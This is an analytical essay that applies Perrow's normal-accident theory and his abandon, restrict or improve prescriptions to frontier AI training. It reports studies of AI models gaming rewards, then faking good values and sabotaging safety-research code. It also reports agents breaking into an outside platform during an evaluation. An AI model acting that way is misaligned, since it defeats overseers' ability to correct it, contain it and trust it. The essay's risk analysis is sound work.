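# Perrow's abandon, restrict and improve prescriptions applied to frontier AI training

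## What did Perrow propose, and how did he sort technologies?

*Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies*, a 1984 book by the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow, examines why serious accidents happen in nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft, ships and other hazardous systems. Perrow argued that some of these systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. He concluded that society should abandon a few technologies, restrict some others, and tolerate and improve the rest. Each prescription has a counterpart in the current debate over frontier training, which is the training of AI models at or beyond the most capable level reached so far. Some people want a ban or a pause, some want governments to license training, and some want developers to make the training process simpler and slower. Perrow's scheme offers a way to choose among these proposals, provided one applies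 the test he used, which many summaries of the book get wrong.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow's theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the plant's Unit 2 reactor lost much of its cooling water, and over half of its core melted. This kind of reactor has two loops of water. The primary loop carries heat out of the core under high pressure, and the water in the secondary loop absorbs that heat, turns to steam and drives the turbine. *Normal Accidents*, an Ohio University course review of Perrow's book, last revised by Dick Piccard in 2011, traces the accident to perhaps a cup of water that leaked from seals in the equipment that purifies the secondary loop. The leak probably caused a false control signal. Two pumps stopped, and the turbine shut down.

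The emergency pumps came on as designed, but they pumped against valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier and not reopened. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown that they were closed. Heat built up, the reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened on the primary loop to reduce the pressure. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that it was shut, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. These failures all occurred within the first thirteen seconds. Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay still produces a lot of heat. For 140 minutes, the coolant that should have removed this heat drained through the open valve, about 32,000 gallons in all.

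At Three Mile Island, high-pressure pumps had started to inject water, and the operators cut them back. This made the accident much worse, and the President's Commission put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) reconstructs what they could have known. No instrument measured the water level in the core. One gauge showed pressure falling in the core, while another showed it rising in the pressuriser, a tank that cushions the primary loop. The operators feared that the tank would fill up and leave the pipes exposed to damage. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back the water in September 1977, and escaped harm because their reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, the manufacturer, then wrote memos urging a warning to every plant with this equipment. The memos were still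 circulating within the company at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, partly because some of its own experts shared the operators' fear. After the accident the company sent out new instructions, but these proved dangerous at another plant, and it returned to something close to the old ones. Operators have to decide whether to cut back the water before they can tell which kind of accident they are in.

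Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia entry on his theory, that three of the four failures had happened before. Operators would have handled any one of them easily, but the combination caused the trouble. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived in the control room had the insight that saved the rest of the core.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow called an event like this a system accident, or "normal accident". He defined it as "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures" (p. 70, quoted in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s 1985 review, *Normal Accidents*). He contrasted it with the component failure accident, in which one or more parts fail and the failures spread in a sequence the designers had anticipated. "Normal" refers to the nature of the system, not to how often such accidents happen. US nuclear operators at the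 time filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that a tenth of these events were accidents and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year across the industry.

Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, hidden or not quickly understood. Tight coupling is the lack of slack, delay or substitutes between the steps of a process, so that a failure spreads before people can intervene. The 1981 article treats the two as one property, but the book separates them.

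Perrow listed signs of each. In a complex system, unrelated parts sit close together. A single component serves several others, so its failure disables them all at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The system has feedback loops, and its controls interfere with one another. Operators infer its state from indirect readings, and parts of the process remain poorly understood. Proximity alone can create a connection that nobody designed, as in an accident Perrow describes on pages 73 and 74, excerpted in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022). A tanker on the Mississippi, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, scraped a submerged wreck, which happened to gash it where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then past a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

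A technology can be sophisticated without being complex in Perrow's sense. On page 78 he describes the production of fighter planes as linear, his word for interactions that follow a planned or at least visible sequence, and he counts universities as complex. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since linear interactions predominate in every system. Ohio University's review puts the systems most prone to system accidents at perhaps 90 percent linear, and safer ones at 99 percent. Processes that transform their materials, such as chemical reactions and nuclear fission, tend to be more complex than processes that assemble parts, because the people who run transformation processes often know what works without knowing why.

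A tightly coupled process cannot be paused while people think. Its steps must follow a fixed order, only one method works, supplies and staff are barely sufficient, and the only buffers are those the designers built in. Perrow noted in 1981 that the steam generators in the Babcock and Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes in two rival designs. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise, as when a university that loses a teacher finds another or moves the course to next year.

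Perrow plotted technologies by how complex their interactions are and how tightly they are coupled. Dams, power grids and railways are linear and tightly coupled, so a dam failure is easy to understand but nobody can stop it. Assembly lines, trade schools and the post office are linear and loosely coupled. Universities, research and development firms and mines are complex and loosely coupled. Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions and work with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) are complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expected system accidents in this group. The engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) write in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that tight coupling leads to complexity. It may often do so, but dams are tightly coupled without being complex, so a system needs a separate rating for each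 property.

Perrow doubted that better management would be enough for a complex and tightly coupled system, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time to consult and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. Complexity requires that the people nearest the trouble be free to act on their own judgement, because no written procedure covers what they are seeing. He did not see how one organisation could do both. Adding safety devices may not help either. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of zirconium sheet that a safety committee had insisted on came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

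### The policy chart

Perrow's recommendations in *Normal Accidents* rest on a second chart with different axes, which many accounts of the book leave out. Princeton University Press's description of the 1999 edition calls complexity and coupling the "two dimensions of risk" and mentions no other test. Dulac and colleagues report Perrow's conclusion as a rule against building any complex, tightly coupled system whose accidents would be extremely serious. Perrow encouraged this reading himself in his 2001 encyclopedia entry, which goes straight from catastrophic potential to the advice to abandon, shrink or redesign.

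Its horizontal axis is net catastrophic potential, which combines the possible harm from system accidents and from component failure accidents. The vertical axis is the cost of alternatives, meaning what society would give up or pay by doing without the technology. Perrow gave little weight to losses by particular firms. When American biotechnology investors warned that strict safety rules would hand the business to Japan, he replied (pages 310 and 311) that the public would get the same benefits from Japanese products.

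Complexity and coupling affect only the horizontal axis. Together they raise the potential for system accidents, one of the two quantities that axis combines. Tight coupling also affects the other, because an ordinary component failure can make neighbouring components fail, as it does in a dam. But how much harm an accident could do depends on what the system contains and who is near it, and neither property indicates what it would cost to do without the technology. Complexity and coupling therefore do not by themselves decide whether a technology belongs under abandon, restrict or improve, as a comparison of Perrow's two charts shows.

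| Technology | Interactions | Coupling | Prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Complex | Tight | Abandon |
| Recombinant DNA | Complex | Tight | Restrict |
| Chemical plants | Complex | Tight | Tolerate and improve |
| Marine transport | Linear | Tight | Restrict (some of it) |
| Air traffic control | Linear, near the middle | Tight, near the middle | Tolerate and improve |
| Mining | Slightly complex | Fairly loose | Tolerate and improve |

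Nuclear power, recombinant DNA and chemical plants all sit in the same quadrant of the first chart, and Perrow gave each a different prescription.

Perrow divided the policy chart with curves drawn around one corner, where catastrophic potential is high and alternatives are cheap. He would abandon the technologies in that corner, restrict those in the band around it, and tolerate and improve the rest. The shape implies that a very dangerous technology can avoid being abandoned if doing without it would cost enough, and that an easily replaced one can stay if it can't do much harm.

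### The three categories

Perrow put nuclear power and nuclear weapons among the technologies to abandon. Accidents in either could be very large and could harm bystanders and future generations, to whom he gave special weight, and he thought society could manage without both. He wrote that no technological imperative obliges anyone to get power or weapons from the atom when solar power and safe coal-fired plants are within reach (page 11). He conceded that giving up nuclear power would cause "serious" economic dislocation, but thought this might be better than contaminating a populated area (page 347). He also listed unilateral disarmament among the risks that military planners refuse to consider (page 311), and suggested that it could improve economic prospects as well as prevent accidents.

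The case against nuclear power depends heavily on how one judges the alternatives. Perrow's definition of accidents excluded what he called "run of the mill pollution". Smoke and carbon dioxide are part of a coal plant's normal operation, so they do not count on the horizontal axis, and he gave them little weight on the vertical axis. The *Columbia* reviewer objected to this in 1985, citing acid rain. A reader who counts the harm from burning coal will judge the alternatives to nuclear power to be worse than Perrow did, and may move nuclear power out of the "abandon" corner even while accepting everything he wrote about reactors.

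Perrow put some marine transport and recombinant DNA in the category he would restrict. One of his two grounds for restriction was that society probably can't do without a system, but considerable effort could make it less risky. Shipping fits because goods have to move, and Perrow believed that safer ship designs and industry controls would virtually eliminate oil spills. But commercial pressure worked against safety. The captain of the *Torrey Canyon* took a short cut through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours and catch a tide, and the ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil along the coasts of the English Channel. Perrow wrote that new safety equipment mostly encouraged owners to run their ships harder.

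The other ground is that the potential benefits are large enough to justify some risk. This fits recombinant DNA better. By the time of the book, researchers had already made bacteria produce human growth hormone, but biologists themselves had warned about hybrids of unknown infectivity and called for controls. Perrow thought that knowledge of how such organisms would behave in a new environment was extremely limited because the organisms were new (page 296). He still did not recommend abandoning recombinant DNA, so a novel technology with poorly understood dangers does not automatically fall into the abandon category.

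Perrow thought everything else should be tolerated and improved: chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road safety. He judged that the risks of these systems were low, the alternatives expensive, or both, and that the systems were somewhat self-correcting, so modest efforts would make them better. He considered air traffic control a success in reducing both complexity and coupling. None of the mining accidents he examined was a system accident, and their victims were mostly the miners, whom he left out of his count of catastrophes. Chemical plants fit the category less neatly because he knew they were complex and tightly coupled, but their record was fairly good. The deadliest explosion he could cite, at a German plant in 1921, had killed 550 people.

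About half a year after the book appeared, a Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal in India released a cloud of poison gas. Perrow later put the dead at between 4,000 and 10,000. He blamed large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers, as he did for Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez*, so he did not regard Bhopal as a system accident. Bhopal shows why the horizontal axis has to include component failures, because the worst industrial accident of the period happened without any mysterious interaction. Perrow was also somewhat reassured that hundreds of plants with similar potential had operated for decades and there had been only one Bhopal. He reasoned that a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind, a population close by and no warning. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that had the potential of Bhopal but lacked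 those other conditions. Whether this supports leaving chemical plants where he had put them, or only shows that the country had been lucky, is open to argument.

The wording of the prescriptions varies from text to text. The book's closing passage, which the internet research centre CAIDA reproduces, uses the verbs "abandon", "redesign" and "regulate". The encyclopedia entry lists abandonment, sharp reduction, or complete redesign towards linear interactions and looser coupling. The redesign option is relevant to the main engineering criticism of Perrow. Dulac and colleagues argue that the only safety measure he considers is redundancy (duplicate parts and backups), and that he is too pessimistic because many better measures reduce complexity. Most of his examples do concern backups, but he also considered redesign, and the prescription to improve would make little sense otherwise. He was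 pessimistic about particular technologies, above all nuclear power, where he thought the basic process limited how far redesign could go.

### Why he did not calculate

Perrow gave no formula for placing a technology on the chart, and he called his own weighing of risks and costs "impressionistic" (p. 342). He declined to use formal risk assessment, which multiplies the probability of each kind of accident by the deaths or financial losses it would cause.

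Perrow objected partly to the quality of the numbers. By his count, nuclear plants had about 500 reactor-years of operating experience at the time of Three Mile Island, but fewer than 35 of these came from plants of its size, which is very little evidence for estimating the probability of a rare disaster. Experts had declared core melts virtually impossible. After Three Mile Island, Perrow thought it reasonable for the public to wonder (page 320) whether this was the one accident expected in three hundred years or the first of many. Ohio University's review adds a later example from the physicist Richard Feynman. Before the *Challenger* disaster, space shuttle managers put the risk of catastrophe on a flight at about one in 100,000, while engineers closer to the equipment put it at one in 100 or 200.

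Perrow also objected to what risk assessors left out. They count fifty deaths scattered across a state on a holiday weekend the same as fifty deaths in a town of a hundred, though the second event destroys a community. They do not distinguish a risk that someone chooses, such as skiing, from one that a company imposes for profit, and they ignore which social classes bear the risk. Perrow wrote on page 314 that the results all too often favour what elites in business and government already wanted to do.

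The *Columbia* reviewer was not persuaded that Perrow had escaped the problem. The reviewer considered "catastrophic potential" a euphemism for a body count and found his economics "vague and superficial". The complaint about economics is more damaging for anyone who wants to use the scheme, because one of the chart's two axes is economic. Placing technologies on the chart by impression avoids false precision, but it gives people who disagree about a technology no way to settle the matter except by arguing over each coordinate.

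Placements do not have to be permanent. In *Beyond Body Counts*, a review of the book, Steven Kelman asked how far continued experience with nuclear power or genetic engineering would make their interactions less unexpected. In 2001, Perrow allowed that people might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable, but the Fukushima disaster hardened his view. Perrow (2011), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concluded that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist", however much effort people put into them.

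### What frontier training consists of

A frontier model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers called weights that determine how the system turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets these weights, starting with pretraining, in which the network processes huge amounts of text, code and often images. At each step, the network predicts the next fragment, the software measures the error, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of chips do this in parallel for weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

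Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, often in many steps and with tools like a command line or a web browser. A grader, which may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another model, scores the attempts. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. During both stages, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can resume after a hardware fault or roll back if training goes wrong.

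Developers test checkpoints during training and the finished model at the end. They check how capable the model is, whether it has dangerous skills such as breaking into computer networks, and whether it behaves as they intended. Before releasing a model, many also use it inside the company to write software, analyse results and run experiments, including experiments for the next model. A model can therefore have consequences before its public release.

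Where one draws the boundary around frontier AI training affects every rating on Perrow's scales. The training run is only the computation in which the algorithm adjusts the weights. The training pipeline also includes the tools, graders, tests and staff around the run, and the company's internal use of the model. The industry consists of companies in several countries that compete to train models. Engineers can halt a run and return to an earlier checkpoint, but this does not undo what the model has already done elsewhere in the company, or oblige competitors to halt.

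Perrow had the same difficulty with nuclear power. His 1981 article treats a single plant as tightly coupled but the surrounding industry of utilities, manufacturers, laboratories and the regulator as loosely coupled. The slack between these organisations protected each from disturbances in the others. It also weakened the warnings that passed between them, and the operators at Three Mile Island did not learn from the failure of the same kind of valve in Ohio eighteen months earlier.

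## Is frontier training complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense?

Frontier training is complex in Perrow's sense, but how tightly coupled it is depends on whether the term covers only the training run or the wider pipeline. Engineers can stop a training run and resume it later, which gives it slack that a reactor lacks. The wider pipeline has less slack, and that slack is shrinking as companies use their models to build the next ones.

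### Earlier ratings of AI systems

Authors who applied Perrow's two dimensions to AI agreed that it is complex but disagreed about whether it is tightly coupled. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, rated AI systems as complex and tightly coupled. Maas thought AI systems in financial trading or cyberspace might be more tightly coupled than nuclear reactors, because they make and carry out decisions so fast. Maas made an exception for settings such as criminal sentencing, where slow human organisations act on the output and have time to notice an error. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, considered the AI of their day highly complex but not tightly coupled, because few products connected one model to another. They expected the coupling to tighten as such products became more common.

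*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) scores coupling and complexity for each thing a system controls, then uses a grid to convert the two scores into a system accident risk of low, medium, high or catastrophic. It rates the movements of a Roomba vacuum cleaner as medium. HAL-9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is rated high for the spaceship's life support but low for navigation, where there is plenty of time to act. The paper rates the tweets of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into hate speech in 2016, as catastrophic, although the worst damage it lists was to Microsoft's reputation, so a high score on Perrow's two dimensions doesn't imply great harm.

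All these authors mostly rated deployed systems. Maas discussed developers mainly to explain how deadlines and secrecy keep them from learning from errors. Bianchi and colleagues mentioned in passing that some developers use one model's output as the reward for training another. Williams and Yampolskiy came closest to rating training when they wrote that most research AI needs no complex safety measures, since it controls nothing important and only scientists see its outputs. This was reasonable in 2021, but frontier models now use tools during training and write software for the companies that train them. Williams and Yampolskiy also advised repeating an analysis with the system's boundary drawn in different places, which an analysis of frontier training needs to do.

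### Training as a transformation process

Perrow thought system accidents were especially likely in transformation processes, where people know what works but not always why. The transformation usually happens out of sight, so small failures can spread along paths nobody has identified.

Perrow gives an example from a chemical plant (p. 119, excerpted in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*). The start-up procedure was based on the assumption that lowering the fuel gas pressure would directly affect the temperature of the gas leaving a furnace. After a serious failure, an engineer explained that this was not true at every pressure. When there was more fuel than the air supply could burn, the surplus passed unburned into the next part of the furnace, and the temperature the operators were watching did not change. They could follow the procedure and read the instrument correctly but still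 misjudge how far to reduce the pressure.

Gradient training, the repeated adjustment of weights to reduce error, fits Perrow's description well. Engineers choose the data, the size of the network and the learning rate, which is how far each step moves the weights. They know from experience which choices tend to produce a capable model, but they do not decide what the network will learn from a given document. They can copy every weight exactly at any moment, so in one respect they are better informed than the operators at Three Mile Island, who had no gauge for the water level in the core. But their ability to interpret the weights is limited, and they usually can't tell from them what the network learned from a given document.

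Much of the pipeline is closer to an assembly process than a transformation process. Engineers build the computer cluster, the data-loading software and the test programs from separate parts, which they can inspect one at a time. The transformation happens in the weights. Perrow's transformation processes were usually both complex and tightly coupled. A chemical reaction proceeds at its own pace, but engineers can pause a training run, so gradient training can be complex without being tightly coupled.

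### How complex is it?

Perrow's six signs of complexity give the following scores. They are judgements, as his were.

| Sign of complexity | Training run | Training pipeline | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated parts close together | High | High | All skills share the same weights, and models may work near the code that grades them |
| Common-mode connections | High | High | One change to the weights can affect many tasks, and one model may do several jobs |
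| Unfamiliar feedback loops | Medium | High | Graders can reward cheating, and each model helps to build the next |
| Many interacting controls | Medium | High | Data, rewards and prompts alter one another's effects, though engineers can try settings on small models first |
| Indirect information | High | High | Engineers infer what a model has learned from error rates and tests |
| Limited understanding | High | Medium | Nobody can fully explain what the weights encode, but much of the surrounding software is ordinary |

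The best evidence for the high scores comes from experiments in which a narrow change in training altered behaviour not obviously related to it. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned several finished models (trained them a little further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in about 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of questions, compared with none before the fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

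Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for the insecure code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the text was nearly identical in the two cases but implied a different intent. An engineer who checked only the code in the training data would have missed this difference.

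Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar connection in reinforcement learning. Their study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), examined reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any test has run. The researchers taught a model about such tricks and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training where the tricks worked. When the model began to cheat, it also misbehaved more on unrelated tests. It tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 percent of trials, and its private reasoning showed it feigning good values in about half of its answers to questions about its goals.

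Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, with five runs in each condition. Misalignment rose as the cheating began, and it did not rise in the runs that never learned to cheat. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated. A sentence in the prompt thus changed what the model learned from the same reward, which is the kind of interaction between controls that Perrow had in mind. The fix is not dependable, since Jose and Stastny note that another group found no measurable benefit from it in the models that group tested.

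The connection also seems to have a common source. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the misalignment from four unrelated kinds of training data to the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity, which existed before fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model without the fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4 percent. This resembles a common-mode failure. Misalignment also increased when the experimenters spread a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects.

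Indirect information is a problem even for researchers who are looking for misalignment. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent the misalignment in advance by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Every check of the model's beliefs suggested success. The model described reward hacking favourably, kept this view when challenged and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in a similar way.

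There are reasons not to set these scores too high. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists reproductions of emergent misalignment with bad medical advice and other data, but it cites an objection by Minder and colleagues that narrow datasets are an unrealistic proxy for full training, which mixes in much harmless material. Anthropic's study partly answers this objection because it used real training tasks, though the researchers had chosen tasks that the model could cheat on. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment varied across questions, and they could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The experiments establish that hidden connections exist, but not how often they matter in a full frontier run.

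Perrow also allowed that complexity can fall with experience. He wrote (pages 4 and 5) that many production processes probably began as complex and tightly coupled, and that better designs and procedures then removed the unsuspected interactions. Research into the causes of emergent misalignment could help remove such interactions from training. But each new model is larger or trained differently, so engineers cannot be sure that what they learned about the last one still holds.

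Emergent misalignment is evidence of complexity, but it is not a system accident by Perrow's definition, because a flawed grader is a single failure and the definition requires several failures to interact. The Anthropic study shows how other failures could interact with this one. After ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, the misaligned model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. A developer with a flawed grader, safety training that covers only chats, and tests that resemble chats would have three ordinary weaknesses that together conceal a misaligned model.

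### Models that help to build models

Feedback loops are the sign of complexity that has changed most since the earlier ratings. There is one loop within the training run, where the model's behaviour affects the signal that trains it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained assistants on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to exploit. The assistants went from gaming the rules in simple ways to manipulating the reward itself. A larger loop connects each model to its successor, because developers use their models for research.

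METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured this larger loop at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its staff examined internal data on training and unreleased models and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the findings. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

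METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this share was uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic staff who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because it came from informal polls.

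People are still involved in the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned AI speeds it up mainly by assisting researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions. One of them, as he summarised it in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

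A strong feedback loop is not complex if people designed it and understand it, and Anthropic intends its models to speed up research. But the strength of this loop was unfamiliar even to specialists. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, then one of 1.7 times. The figure reached 1.9 only when METR included newer unreleased models. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in the result.

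The loop could also carry faults from one model to the next. A model that has learned to cheat on coding tasks might write tests or graders for its successor, and the model in Anthropic's 2025 experiment sabotaged similar code. METR measured the loop's speed, not whether it carries faults, so this possibility is an inference from the experiments. That possibility is the main reason for scoring the pipeline higher than the run on feedback.

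### How tightly coupled is it?

The scores for coupling are more mixed.

| Sign of tight coupling | Training run | Training pipeline | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay impossible | Loose | Medium | A run can wait at a checkpoint, but what a model does with its tools takes effect at once |
| Fixed sequence | Tight | Medium | Each update builds on the one before, while developers can repeat or reorder tests |
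| Only one method | Medium | Loose | Frontier models rely on gradient training, but there are many recipes and many ways to test |
| Little slack | Medium | Medium, tightening | Clusters can hold spare chips, but new models follow one another quickly |
| Buffers only by design | Loose | Medium | Rollback works for unforeseen faults, but only for faults in the weights |
| Few substitutes | Loose | Medium | One chip can replace another, but a grader or model that many teams share is harder to replace |

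Training runs stop and restart often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining Meta's largest model on up to about 16,000 chips, or about one every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of these, and it attributed about 78 percent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three interruptions required significant intervention by engineers, and software handled the rest. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of the period on useful training.

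In Perrow's terms, the hardware failures were incidents, not accidents. According to Ohio University's review, an incident may shut down the whole system as long as the damage stays within a part or unit. The chips are tightly coupled. They work through each step together, so one failed chip can halt thousands of others within moments. The halt does little harm because the last checkpoint is intact. Unlike a reactor, which still needs cooling after a shutdown, a training run can stay stopped indefinitely.

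Perrow's table (page 96) lists designed-in buffers under tight coupling and buffers that people happen to find at hand under loose coupling, so one could object that checkpoints are a sign of tight coupling. He reasoned that designers can provide only for failures they have thought of. But rollback is more general than the safety devices he described. An emergency pump helps only if the coolant fails in certain ways, while an old checkpoint can undo any fault that entered the weights after it was saved, even one that nobody imagined.

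Returning to an earlier checkpoint works only if engineers notice the fault and have a copy from before it arose. Keeping copies is easy, but noticing the fault is harder, as the synthetic-document experiment showed, and a company could train for months from a checkpoint with a hidden flaw. Repairing the finished model may not substitute for going back. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, editing the weights after fine-tuning left the misaligned disposition in place.

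Rollback also can't undo what a model has done outside its weights. By the time engineers discard a faulty checkpoint, the model may have written code that other teams use or produced training data for another model. It may also have acted on computers elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The time available to intervene in such cases depends on how fast the model acts and how closely people or software are watching.

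How much slack the pipeline has depends on the comparison. Operators at Three Mile Island had minutes and AI developers usually have weeks, so by that standard even a company working at twice its old speed is loosely coupled. But Ohio University's review describes slack relative to how long people take to think, and people need far longer to understand a new kind of behaviour in a model than to read a gauge. Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in early 2025, and researchers were still working out its mechanism in the summer of 2026. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. A developer can therefore train several models before researchers fully explain an odd result in an earlier one.

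Competition can reduce slack without any change in the technology. Perrow made this point about the *Torrey Canyon*, the tanker whose captain took a short cut to catch the tide. He wrote that pressure to save time had left less slack and brought hazards closer together, which moved the ship towards the complex and tightly coupled corner of his chart (p. 184). A developer that shortens its tests to release a model sooner moves in the same direction, while adding a waiting period has the opposite effect.

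### Research firm or recombinant DNA?

Frontier training has something in common with two complex systems on Perrow's chart: the loosely coupled research firm and tightly coupled recombinant DNA. The training run alone is more like the research firm. Its steps follow a more rigid order than laboratory work, but a failed run, like a failed experiment, mainly wastes time and money, and engineers can repeat it with different settings.

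Recombinant DNA is the better match for the pipeline, even though the pipeline's coupling scores are mostly medium. Biologists can also pause their work by freezing a culture and returning to it months later, much as engineers save a checkpoint. Perrow most likely rated recombinant DNA as tightly coupled because an escaped organism could multiply where nobody could call it back. He wrote on page 296 that such a connection may be hard to understand or trace to its source even after it occurs.

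Perrow used the term "eco-system accident" for cases in which a system's boundaries turn out to be wider than anyone expected. In one of his examples of unexpected environmental effects, the US army pumped contaminated water into a well two miles deep at an arsenal near Denver. About six weeks later, earthquakes began in the city, which had not had one for 81 years, and they continued until about two years after the pumping stopped. Halting a training pipeline likewise does not halt its effects wherever a model can act on outside computers or pass its faults to other models. The comparison is imperfect because a model needs chips to run on, and a company can switch off its own chips, whereas bacteria released into the environment can feed themselves. The comparison would fit poorly for a pipeline that kept its models away from outside networks and did not use them to build their successors.

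The industry as a whole is more like a group of research firms. A failed run at one company doesn't directly disrupt its competitors' runs, since none of them needs another company's model to finish its own. Companies do affect one another's pace, and many use similar methods and chips, so a flaw in a common method could appear at several companies at once.

Loose coupling between companies also weakens the warnings that pass between them, as it did in the nuclear industry before Three Mile Island. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this, saying the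 details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave other developers with less evidence for judging whether the same loop is speeding up in their own pipelines.

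## How large a catastrophe could an accident in frontier training cause?

Accidents in frontier training have so far exposed data and cost money, but have caused no known deaths. Perrow, however, rated technologies by the harm an accident could do, and by that measure frontier training ranks at least as high as chemical plants and possibly as high as nuclear weapons. The range is wide mainly because experts disagree about whether people could permanently lose control of an AI model.

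### How Perrow measured catastrophe

Perrow sorted accident victims into four classes. First-party victims operate the system, and second-party victims work near it or use it, as a ship's passengers do. Third-party victims are bystanders, and fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations. In a passage that the *Columbia* reviewer quotes, Perrow observed that the number of people involved generally rises from one class to the next, while the risks become less well compensated and less well known.

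Perrow ignored first-party victims and counted an accident as a catastrophe if it killed more than 100 second-party victims. He said a threshold of 200 would have led to the same analysis (p. 343). For bystanders and future generations, he ranked technologies by how many people an accident might harm. Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA ranked highest, with thousands or millions of potential victims. Chemical plants and ships with dangerous cargoes ranked somewhat lower, normally with hundreds of potential victims.

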